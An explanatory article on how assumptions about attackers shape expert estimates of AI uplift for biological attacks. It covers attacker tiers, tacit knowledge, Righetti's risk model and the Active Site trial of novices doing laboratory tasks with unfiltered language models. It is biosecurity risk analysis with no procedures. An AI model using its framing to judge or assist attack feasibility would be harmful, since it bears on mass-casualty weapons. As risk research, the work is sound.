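# How assumptions about the attacker shape expert judgments of AI uplift

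## What uplift is, and which attackers experts have in mind

In research on AI misuse, *uplift* means how much an AI model improves someone's ability to do harm. Developers, governments and academics try to measure it mainly for biological and cyber attacks, where they fear that a model might give many more people a rare and dangerous skill. They disagree about how large uplift is, partly because they disagree about what the models can do and how far to trust the tests, and partly because they have different attackers in mind. A result that settles the question for one kind of attacker may have no bearing on another.

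Take a single trial. Active Site, a research organisation, gave novices laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of the work of building a virus. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, summarise the result: among 153 participants, access to the language models of mid-2025 did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks. Suppose two experts accept this finding without reservation. One of them has a student in mind, working alone, and she concludes that the danger is small for now. Her colleague has a government laboratory in mind, with a staff who could do all of those tasks before language models existed, and he still calls the danger serious, because the trial enrolled nobody like the people he worries about. Neither has misread the trial. (It gives him no support either, and he needs other evidence for his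 alarm.)

The two experts are invented, but real experts hold each position. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, judged AI highly unlikely to give dramatic capabilities to an unskilled actor. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people should worry about AI helping "even the Russian Federation" to build things worse than any yet seen. These positions are compatible, though they can look opposed.

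### The basic terms

Uplift is how much better a given person or group does a harmful task with an AI model than without it. If a trial found that a model enabled ten more science graduates in every hundred to complete a difficult laboratory procedure, the uplift for science graduates would be ten percentage points. Righetti (2025) takes an effect of that size as a threshold for concern in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research institute GovAI.

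The words "a given person or group" matter here, and not every definition includes them. Chan and colleagues define capability uplift as AI systems' ability to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise, although they also insist that it varies across actors. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) defines "real uplift" as an AI system raising a naive actor's skills to the point of competence at a complex technical task. By that definition, a state's weapons scientist can never receive uplift, because he is already competent. The definition is harmless in a study of beginners but misleading when someone applies the study's result to states.

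The *baseline* is what the attacker could already do with the internet, books, colleagues and existing tools. A student has a search engine and a textbook, while a weapons scientist has a staffed laboratory. Even the student's baseline is not negligible. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that much, if not all, of the sensitive knowledge in chatbots is already available to anyone who searches the internet with above-average skill. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes more broadly that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI.

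A *threat actor* is a real or hypothetical attacker, which may be a person, group or state. A real example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that failed several times to make biological agents and then turned to sarin gas. A *threat model* describes who attacks, with what, by which steps and to what harm. Righetti's threat model is "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one to five people, acting without orders from any organisation, engineer a virus and cause an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 within three years. He says that anthrax attacks and misuse by states need separate analysis.

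An *attack chain* is the sequence of steps from intention to harm, each of which can fail. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), the biological chain runs from a malicious intention to an idea, then to biological data, and then to something alive, which the attacker still has to grow, test and disperse. In computer security, the defence company Lockheed Martin divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final aim. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that such schemes describe what attackers do but not who they are.

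A *bottleneck* is the step or resource whose lack stops a particular attacker, so that easing the other steps changes little. For example, criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment, and gangs lend this software to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks. At a workshop for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts remarked that the hardest barrier for a would-be affiliate is getting a gang to accept him, which is not a technical problem. The gang LockBit asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. A model that writes excellent code does not help an applicant who cannot pay that deposit. Other participants thought that a newcomer could skip the gang and reuse old published code, in which case he would have a different bottleneck.

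A simple example shows why bottlenecks matter. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of four and a 1% chance of completing the fifth. His overall chance of success is about 0.66%. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this to only 1%, while a model that raised the hard step from 1% to 10% would raise it to about 6.6%. Which step is hardest depends on the attacker. Many of the specialists Righetti interviewed denied that any single technical step in biology blocks every attempt, and preferred to describe layers of defence, each with holes.

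### The attacker ladder

Labels like "low-skilled" are too loose for this kind of reasoning, so analysts have tried to grade attackers. Righetti's grading has five tiers.

| Tier | People | Training and facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5 | No more than an undergraduate degree; a basic set-up at home | $10,000–$1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5 | PhDs in a relevant field; perhaps access to a university facility | $10,000–$1 million |
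| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | A moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million–$100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs | Purpose-built facilities; plausibly a link to a state | $10 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team from industry and academia | State-of-the-art facilities; probably a link to a state | From over $100 million to $10 billion |

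Righetti credits the criteria behind his taxonomy to guidelines from the US standards agency NIST. His tiers closely follow those that Sophie Rose and colleagues at CLTR published in 2024, four of which appear in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Righetti's bottom tier includes better-trained people than CLTR's, because his non-expert may hold a degree while CLTR's novice has less than undergraduate-level knowledge of biology. His tiers for highly skilled individuals and moderately capable groups admit weaker attackers than CLTR's. A PhD is enough for his highly skilled individual, while CLTR's has post-doctoral expertise, and his moderately capable group needs only more than tens of researchers, while CLTR's employs hundreds. Righetti also gives every tier a budget, which the Shanghai version lacks.

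The chance of success does not necessarily rise with each rung. Righetti reports that Rose and colleagues gave novices a 0–5% chance of succeeding with a pandemic pathogen today, highly skilled individuals 55–75%, and somewhat capable groups only 40–50%. The ladder ranks actors by their people, training and money, not by danger or intent. A university department would easily qualify for the third rung, and Righetti has to estimate separately how many capable people would ever want to attack.

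The everyday labels fit the ladder only roughly. "Novice" belongs on the bottom rung, but sources disagree about who counts as one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, defines a non-expert as having at least minimal technical education. CSET's "scientifically naive" user has little or none. Righetti estimates that about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics could do the laboratory part of making a virus today, compared with about 0.1% of people without one. These figures are judgements, but if they are even roughly right, the success rate without AI could differ tenfold between two studies of "novices".

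The term "insider" fits the ladder worse, because insiders are distinguished by legitimate access, which the ladder doesn't measure. A skilled insider would most obviously go on the second rung with the other PhDs. But Chan and colleagues stress that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, and a technician with the right keys might do that as well as a professor. Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom investigators suspected of sending the anthrax letters of 2001, was a highly skilled insider. Righetti also gives him as an example of a lone wolf, a term that concerns who gives the orders and not what the attacker knows. Zhang reports that the RAND Corporation's ladder for a different threat, the theft of AI models, places insiders on the same rung as cybercrime syndicates.

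Analysts cannot place a "terrorist group" on a budget rung from the label alone, because they must also decide whether to grade the organisation or the operation. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, by an estimate that Righetti cites, which puts it on the third rung. Al-Qaeda's income of about $30 million a year would put it there too, but it spent only about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which would put it on the rungs for individuals.

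State programmes vary widely in budget. Righetti cites estimates of $35 billion for the Soviet biological weapons programme, which is above the highest bracket, $700 million for the American one, $80 million for Iraq's and $30 million for South Africa's. On these figures, South Africa spent about half as much as the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, though Righetti marks only the cult's figure as adjusted for inflation. An expert who pictures "a state" may therefore be picturing the Soviet Union or a programme smaller than Aum Shinrikyo's, and a model might have added a good deal to a small programme even if it would add nothing to the Soviet one.

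This suggests that a single ladder combines too many things into one ranking, and Zhang proposes describing attackers by six separate attributes instead. The ladder is still the best shorthand available, as long as its users say which version they mean.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The ladder sorts attackers largely by training. The main reason to think training matters is *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practice or from colleagues. Sceptics about uplift often argue that a model can only supply words, and that words don't contain the skill that matters. The strength of this argument depends on which kind of tacit knowledge the attacker lacks. The usual classification goes back to the sociologist Harry Collins. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation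 SecureBio, distinguish weak, somatic and communal forms.

*Weak* tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down, and may have, but that in practice stays unwritten or hard to find. For example, a published method may omit a detail that its authors would gladly explain over the phone. The sceptic's argument is weakest for this kind of knowledge. Righetti notes that models can often answer questions that people had thought required "tracking down authors of relevant papers".

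*Somatic* tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience, such as a steady hand with a pipette. A beginner can learn from a model what to practise and what a good result looks like, but still has to practise. *Communal* tacit knowledge is shared by people who work together, such as the habits laboratory members use to divide a task and catch one another's mistakes. Jia and colleagues add that such practices can, in principle, still count as weak or somatic. Communal knowledge is a particular problem for a person working alone, because private study can't replace colleagues.

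"Tacit knowledge is a barrier" therefore means different things for different attackers. A student may lack all three kinds of tacit knowledge. A virologist working alone has the manual skill and much of the judgement, but lacks a team. A new state programme can hire virologists but may still fail to get them working as a team.

Jia and colleagues think the classification is useful but distracts from the more practical question of how long each skill takes to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, and that learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They object that people lump these skills together and so see one large barrier instead of several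 small ones and a few large ones. They add that some of the hardest skills are unnecessary for a dangerous outcome.

This is a serious challenge to the sceptics, but the estimates of learning time come from scientists' own laboratory experience, about sixty years in total, rather than from a trial. An attacker who has to keep his purpose secret will also tend to learn at the slower, unsupervised pace. Earlier experts disagreed too. In 2015 a World Health Organization working group thought that a skilled technician, or undergraduates already working with viruses, could recreate a known virus with sustained effort. Righetti contrasts this view with Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which presents the work as much harder, and he rates the evidence on this point as limited.

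### Why biology dominates the evidence

Most of the relevant studies concern biology, and the first reason is the scale of the possible harm. Shanghai AI Lab ranks biological threats ahead of chemical ones because they are cheap relative to the damage they do, easy to conceal, potentially virulent and able to disrupt whole societies. Righetti calculates that, because the average epidemic kills about 300,000 people, raising the yearly chance of one by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year. By contrast, he cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019.

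That small total is also why biology has so many experiments. Analysts of cyber attacks can study a long record of real intrusions, but biological attacks are so rare that researchers have to produce their own evidence through trials, tests of models and surveys of experts. They must first choose which attacker to study, and there is a reasonable case for choosing the weakest. Righetti concentrates on lone non-experts partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for a model to make a difference. He says the result is better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk, since it leaves out any help AI might give more capable attackers.

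## Why the same model helps one attacker and not another

A model's uplift can be judged only for a specified attacker, task, harm and baseline. A study of the weakest attackers can therefore give a lower bound on the risk, but not a single uplift figure for the model. A hypothetical attack shows how each of the four affects the result.

The attack has four steps, and the attacker has to complete them all. A novice and a state programme each make one attempt. For both, a language model raises the chance of completing the laboratory work by ten percentage points and does not affect the other steps.

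| Step | Novice | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 90% |
| Obtaining materials | 40% | 90% |
| Laboratory work | 1%, rising to 11% | 80%, rising to 90% |
| Release | 50% | 90% |
| Whole attack | 0.1%, rising to 1.1% | 58%, rising to 66% |

The model makes the novice eleven times as likely to succeed but raises the state's chance by only an eighth. These figures measure *relative uplift*, the proportional gain over the baseline. *Absolute uplift*, the added expected harm, is larger for the state. If a successful attack by either attacker kills 1,000 people, the model adds 10 expected deaths to the novice's attempt and 73 to the state's. Two experts who read the table correctly could therefore disagree about which attacker benefits more, if one uses relative uplift and the other uses absolute uplift.

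When the steps are independent, a model that helps with one step changes the chance of overall success by the same proportion as it changes the chance of completing that step. A rise from 1% to 11% is proportionally much larger than a rise from 80% to 90%. The absolute change in the chance of overall success is the ten-point gain multiplied by the chance of completing all the other steps, which is 10% for the novice and 73% for the state. Relative uplift therefore tends to be largest for attackers who are bad at the step the model helps with, and absolute uplift for attackers who are good at all the others.

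Which task the model helps with matters just as much, because the novice is most likely to fail at the laboratory work. If the model adds its ten points to planning instead, his overall chance of success rises by only a fifth, from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The number of attackers who make an attempt, and the number of people each attack would kill, can reverse the ranking again. If ten novices make an attempt for every state that does, the model adds 100 expected deaths through the novices and 73 through the state. If the state's weapon would kill 100,000 people rather than 1,000, the model adds 7,300 expected deaths through the state, far more than through the novices.

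Uplift also depends on the baseline. Suppose the novice already had an older model, which had raised his chance of succeeding at the laboratory work from 1% to 6%. The new model still raises it to 11%, but that is less than double what he had before. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one could report a series of modest gains, while someone who compares the latest release with a search engine would report a very large one.

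Calling the help "the same" for both attackers also requires an assumption about how it changes their chances of success. A model that halved the chance of failure at the laboratory step would take the state from 80% to 90%, as before, but it would take the novice from 1% to just over 50%. Nobody can tell from a model's score on a biology test which description of the help is right. Shanghai AI Lab ran into this limit when it tested 18 language models and sorted them into green, yellow and red zones of risk. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and it said that any firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling.

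### Lowering the floor and raising the ceiling

The invented model improved the odds of an attack that was already possible. A model might also make a worse attack possible, and the two effects help different attackers. The *floor* is the least skill someone needs to cause a known harm, and the *ceiling* is the worst harm the most capable attacker can cause.

The distinction owes much to Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which applied it to two kinds of software. Sandbrink argued that language models would mainly lower barriers by giving more people access to existing knowledge and skills. "Biological design tools", his term for systems that learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents, would mainly raise the ceiling. On their own, these tools would let the few people already capable of misuse do greater harm. Sandbrink's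 greatest concern is the combination, in which many people gain access to the higher ceiling.

The pairing makes sense given what each kind of attacker lacks. A language model can explain a method and help work out why an experiment failed, but a trained scientist can often do both without it. Sandbrink expected such assistants to supply much of the weak tacit knowledge and, because they draw on many disciplines at once, some of the communal kind, but to do little for muscle memory. A design tool offers little to someone without the skill, time and money still needed to turn a design into something physical.

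Lowering barriers can help experts as well as beginners. Sandbrink suggests that a chatbot might have cleared up a basic misunderstanding that may have held back Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist, who had a PhD in virology. Language models and biological design tools also overlap. Sandbrink notes that language models trained further on biological data could become the most powerful design tools, and that design tools would also lower barriers if their designs worked without laboratory testing. He was writing in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, and called many of these risks speculative. The distinction has remained more useful for classifying effects than for classifying products.

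How much a model helps also depends on how much room the attacker has left to improve. Rose and colleagues estimate that a novice has at most a 5% chance of success with a pandemic pathogen, while a highly skilled individual has at least a 55% chance. A model could in principle multiply the novice's chance twentyfold or more, but it can't double the skilled individual's. A capability that teaches existing skills therefore has its largest relative effect on the least skilled attackers. To change much for more skilled attackers, a model would have to give them an ability they don't already have, or give it to far more of them.

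Righetti makes this matching explicit with three hypothetical capabilities. An "AI Lab Coach" would teach laboratory skills, and an "AI Ops Coach" would help with the practical side of an attack, such as obtaining materials and staying undetected. Both mostly lower the floor. "Virus Discovery" would identify more dangerous viruses. The specialists he interviewed thought a lone individual was very unlikely to do this unaided, since professional groups struggle with it. This capability is closer to raising the ceiling, and it would help anyone who could already do the laboratory work.

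### Righetti's six numbers

To turn these capabilities into a risk, Righetti multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also succeed outside it, without being caught
- the yearly rate at which such people would actually try
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths
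- the number of deaths if it does

The first five give the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker, and the sixth turns that chance into expected deaths.

Righetti works out the first four separately for three populations: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. For the biologists, for example, he starts with the roughly 2,600 suitable PhDs the United States produces each year. He counts the equivalent of 16 yearly cohorts, since older skills go out of date, assumes that 60% of these people could afford the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. That gives roughly 100,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after checking it against private estimates.

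Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Righetti chose 20% for the PhDs, after considering Rose and colleagues' range of 55–75%, a survey that implied about 11%, and a rough comparison with error rates in other technical work that implied about 13%. His 1% for STEM graduates averages over people who would persist for very different lengths of time. He assumes that the number of people still trying roughly halves each time the required effort doubles, so that only 8% of those willing to spend a month on the project would spend a year. But the survey's median answers put a graduate's chance of success at 0.8% after three months of effort and 7% after twelve. From these figures, he calculates that about 63% of the graduates' expected successes come from the few who would keep going for at least a year. A model that helped only those few would not help most would-be attackers, who give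 up within months.

His main scenario is a future AI system that crosses two thresholds, with no new safeguards in place. In a randomised trial lasting three months, it enables an extra ten in every hundred STEM graduates to make a virus of moderate complexity. It also helps graduates to write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9, where teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study. (The control group in the imagined laboratory trial has the internet and AI models of 2023, so even here the baseline is not a world without AI.)

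Only one of the gains in the scenario comes from the trial result. Righetti chose the others by judgement. He supposes that the system would double the PhDs' rate of laboratory success, raise everyone else's from 0.05% to 1%, and make people without a PhD twice as likely to try.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
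| Could do the laboratory work | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.05%, rising to 1% |
| Of those, would succeed outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people a year | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
| Share of the risk before | 76% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of the risk after | 21% | 61% | 18% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. Before the AI system arrives, taking 20% of the 150,000 PhDs and then 65% of that group leaves 19,500 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million, they contribute a 0.59% chance of an attack each year. The 52,000 capable graduates contribute 0.16%, and the 26,000 capable people in the last group contribute 0.03%. Righetti assumes that about one attack in five becomes an epidemic, which brings the total to 0.15% a year. With the AI system, the same calculation gives 1.13%. His own figure is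 1.05%, which he rounds to 1.0% in the abstract. It comes from simulations that draw each uncertain quantity at random many times, so a small difference is expected.

Biology PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted but pose three-quarters of the risk before uplift. After uplift, graduates pose three-fifths of the risk, even though the risk from PhDs has doubled. Relative and absolute uplift again rank the groups differently. Relative uplift is largest for people with neither qualification, whose contribution to the risk grows fortyfold, compared with 22-fold for graduates. In absolute terms, graduates add more than three times as much risk as people with neither qualification.

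The table in Righetti's executive summary contains a labeling mistake that affects anyone checking these shares against it. He labels the third quantity as the percentage who would be caught or stopped, and gives 67%, 33% and 33%. In the chapter on the parameters, similar figures (65%, 26% and 26%) appear as success rates, and he explains that PhDs do better because they can give more legitimate-looking reasons for their work. Read literally, the label would make the graduates the most dangerous group before any help from AI, with 48% of the risk compared with 36% for the PhDs. It would also imply about 278,000 capable people, while Righetti's printed total is 89,000. The values in the parameter chapter give a much closer total of 97,500.

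Righetti puts the average death toll of such an epidemic at 2.5 million, and reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Multiplying the yearly chance of an epidemic by that death toll gives about twice as many deaths in both cases, probably because his headline figures are medians from his simulations, and multiplying the medians of very skewed quantities doesn't generally give the median of their product.

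In a second scenario, he assumes the system can also discover viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000 in his simulations, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. But he now assumes 10 million deaths per epidemic instead of 2.5 million, and expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year. Someone who counted only capable attackers would see no uplift from the added capability.

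### How firm the result is

The PhDs' early lead depends heavily on a guess about motive. Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as STEM graduates with the same ability. His reasons are that they know such weapons are possible, that they have a better chance of success, and that the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a specialist. Four of his reviewers thought people with technical degrees are less prone to radicalise, and two thought the opposite.

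If the PhDs are no more motivated than the graduates, the initial risk falls to 0.05% a year, and the graduates account for 65% of it. The AI system then raises the risk to 0.92%, a 19-fold increase instead of a sevenfold one. Suppose instead that Rose and colleagues are right about highly skilled individuals, and that the PhDs already manage the laboratory work 65% of the time and gain nothing from AI. The risk then rises from 0.42% to 1.27%, only a threefold increase.

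The system adds between 0.8 and 1 percentage point a year in all of these versions. Relative uplift ranges from three to nineteen because its denominator depends on how dangerous the experts already are, which has little to do with the model. Two analysts could therefore agree completely about how much AI helps graduates and still report very different multiples. The absolute figure is the better guide for decisions about safeguards, although it is still subject to all the uncertainty about intent and the size of the harm.

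Righetti asked six subject specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, to put their own numbers into the model. They could also override its output. The table compares their median answers with his and with the closest comparable result from a larger survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters.

| | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Relative increase | Percentage points added |
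|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7-fold | 0.9 |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6-fold | 0.5 |
| The six specialists alone | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3-fold | 0.4 |
| Larger survey | 0.3% | about 2% | about 7-fold | about 1.7 |

(The summary page for Righetti's report gives 0.1% and 0.6% as his own conclusion, but these match the reviewers' medians.)

The eleven reviewers may have agreed with Righetti partly because they had read a draft containing his estimates, as he acknowledges. The larger group had not seen his estimates, so its answer is better evidence, but he suspects that its starting figure may include laboratory accidents. Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. For some quantities, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. Righetti's own 90% range for the risk after the AI system arrives runs from 0.15% to nearly 13%, and the low end equals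 his central estimate for the risk before it arrives.

### When the steps are not independent

A common objection to multiplying the steps' success probabilities is that the steps are correlated. Someone who gets through one difficult step is probably unusually able or determined, and so more likely than average to get through the next. Righetti gives the example of a surgeon who has completed ten operations without a mistake. The surgeon's eleventh operation is probably safer than average.

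Estimates based on the average attacker can greatly understate how many attackers will succeed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who must each complete two steps, ten are skilled and have an 80% chance at each step, while the other 990 have a 1% chance at each. The average chance per step is 1.8%, and squaring that average gives an estimate of 0.3 successes across the whole group. The correct expected number is 6.5, about twenty times as many, and nearly all of those successes come from the skilled ten.

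Multiplying separately for each group gives the correct result, 6.4 successes from the skilled and 0.1 from the rest. The mistake was to multiply for an average person who doesn't exist. To that extent, the objection is an argument for specifying the attacker, and Righetti's three populations partly address it.

The 20 million STEM graduates also differ among themselves, so Righetti estimates the chance of succeeding outside the laboratory only for people who have already succeeded inside it. He starts from about 20% for novices in general and adjusts this upwards by judgement, to 50% in his text but 26% in his table. With either figure, the PhDs account for the larger share of the risk before the AI system and the graduates for the larger share afterwards. At 50%, those shares are 63% and 68%. Before the AI system, the graduates' share would equal the PhDs' only if every graduate who succeeded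 in the laboratory also succeeded outside it.

Several reviewers disliked the whole procedure. One found the two kinds of success too intertwined to separate. Another pointed out that a person who is good at the science may be bad at keeping secrets, which would make the correlation weaker than Righetti supposes.

AI also affects the correlation between success in the laboratory and success at other tasks. The few graduates who could do the laboratory work unaided are exceptional, but the extra ten in every hundred who could do it with a model are more ordinary and will probably be worse at everything else. Righetti assumes that the model's help with planning roughly makes up for this, so he leaves the figure at 26%. If it fell to 20%, the final risk would be 0.92% a year instead of 1.13%. The difference is modest, but when interpreting laboratory trials it is useful to remember that the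 people who succeed at one step only with a model's help may be the most likely to fail at the next.

### When more people try

The assumption that easier attacks attract more attackers has a much larger effect on the estimated risk. If we add the gains in Righetti's scenario one at a time, the trial result for STEM graduates raises the yearly risk from 0.15% to 0.47%. Doubling the PhDs' laboratory success raises it to 0.58%, and helping everyone else raises it to 0.68%. The remaining rise, to 1.13%, comes from supposing that people without PhDs would become twice as willing to try. Nearly half of the total increase therefore depends on a change in behaviour that a laboratory trial doesn't measure.

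A model could plausibly raise the risk of an attack through its reputation as well as its abilities. Sandbrink suggested that if AI assistants made difficult laboratory work look more achievable, more people might attempt it, and one of them might succeed. Righetti adds that a person who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success will be less tempted than one who expects three months' work and a 20% chance.

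There are also good reasons to doubt that better laboratory advice would lead to more attempts. Most terrorists don't want to kill as many people as possible, and those who act alone usually choose simple plots. Better advice would not change either tendency, and explosives would still be easier to use than biological weapons. Righetti cites a finding that even COVID-19 did not seem to make biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of al-Qaeda or the Islamic State, although lone attackers may be different. One reviewer expected attempts to increase in every group, perhaps most among the graduates. Another considered raising the numbers but decided this was too speculative.

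Righetti also doubles willingness for everyone except the PhDs, although in his scenario their chance of laboratory success doubles too. If their willingness also doubled, the final risk would be 1.36% a year. PhDs would account for about a third of that risk, and graduates would still have the largest share, at half.

Ability and willingness matter most in combination. When Righetti raises only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only their willingness, to one attempt per million capable people, deaths stay below 33,000. When he raises both, they exceed 100,000. Evidence on willingness is poor even for much simpler weapons. Public records imply about one incident involving the toxin ricin every three years in the United States, but some of the specialists he consulted felt sure that more than ten people a year there intend to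 use it. He thinks government agencies, which can see unpublished cases, may be better placed than outside researchers to narrow the range of estimates.

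## The lone novice

Much of the argument about AI and biological weapons concerns an imagined person who works alone, has no laboratory training and wants to kill a great many people. Jia and colleagues observe that researchers and policymakers often concentrate on non-experts like him because know-how is the most obvious thing such people lack. He has the intent, but he lacks the knowledge of what to do and the hands-on skill to do it properly.

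Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues for alarm in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his warning that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Amodei thinks there may be many such people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. AI would make this much difference only if few people until now have had both the ability and the motive. Transformer's feature supports that assumption, stating that people with a motive for a biological attack seldom have the expertise and resources to carry one out.

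One of the sceptics' two replies is that text can't teach practice. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, stresses the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory procedures require. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who compiled an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes, argues in the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that analysts who think otherwise draw a false analogy with nuclear weapons. She says they look for a barrier in materials and technology, find that anyone can buy the biological equipment, and wrongly conclude that biological weapons are easy to make.

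David Manheim, the founder of a research group on long-term risks, gave the other reply to Transformer: "Most people don't want to do terrorism." Researchers can't run an experiment on that claim, but they can test whether a model helps a novice who does try.

### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Righetti cites this figure in a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. He was also a senior author on the Active Site trial, which tested whether novices could use such answers to complete laboratory work.

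*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 adults recruited around Boston. They counted as novices because none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but about four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from a biological science. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

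Participants attempted five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells growing, assembling pieces of DNA into a specified design and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff did not teach them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody else could. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

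Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

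The last row shows the main measure, which the researchers chose in advance. It represents four people in the AI group and five in the other, a difference that chance easily explains. The result also fits a wide range of true effects. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

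Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added a post-hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks. It suggests that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives a probability of about 85% that the effect is positive. The best guess is therefore that a model helps modestly, but the trial doesn't establish that it does.

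The counts are more informative about absolute uplift. A standard calculation from them gives a 95% interval from about ten percentage points worse with AI to about seven points better. Righetti's threshold for concern, a gain of ten points, lies outside that range, though the comparison is loose because his threshold assumes a longer trial with science graduates. The interval is still a better reason for reassurance than the lack of a significant difference, because at the success rates the researchers saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for rates of 19% and 40%.

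The AI group did make more progress along the way. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but the DNA assembly results are a reason not to assume it, because the AI group led until the last step and then fell behind.

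Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group increasingly believed that models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

The trial was easier than an attack in several ways. Participants had equipment, a supply of materials, a simplified DNA task and hourly pay. They did not have to work in secret or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home, ask anyone a question or continue after the eighth week. Righetti says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the trial setting.

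He also thinks the trial settled part of the experts' disagreement about the baseline. Five of the 76 people with only the internet, or about one in fifteen, completed the core tasks within 156 hours. He told the Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded at all. A sceptic who cites the trial as evidence that AI adds little should accept this finding too. The virus was easier to make than influenza, so one in fifteen is not an estimate of how many novices could make a dangerous one, but it is evidence against the idea that untrained people cannot do this sort of work.

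### Wrong plans and unpractised hands

Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, explained the low success rates to the Hindustan Times by saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". If bad answers caused many of the failures, the trial measured a weakness of the 2025 models as well as of novices, and its results support the view that text can't teach practice less than they first seemed to.

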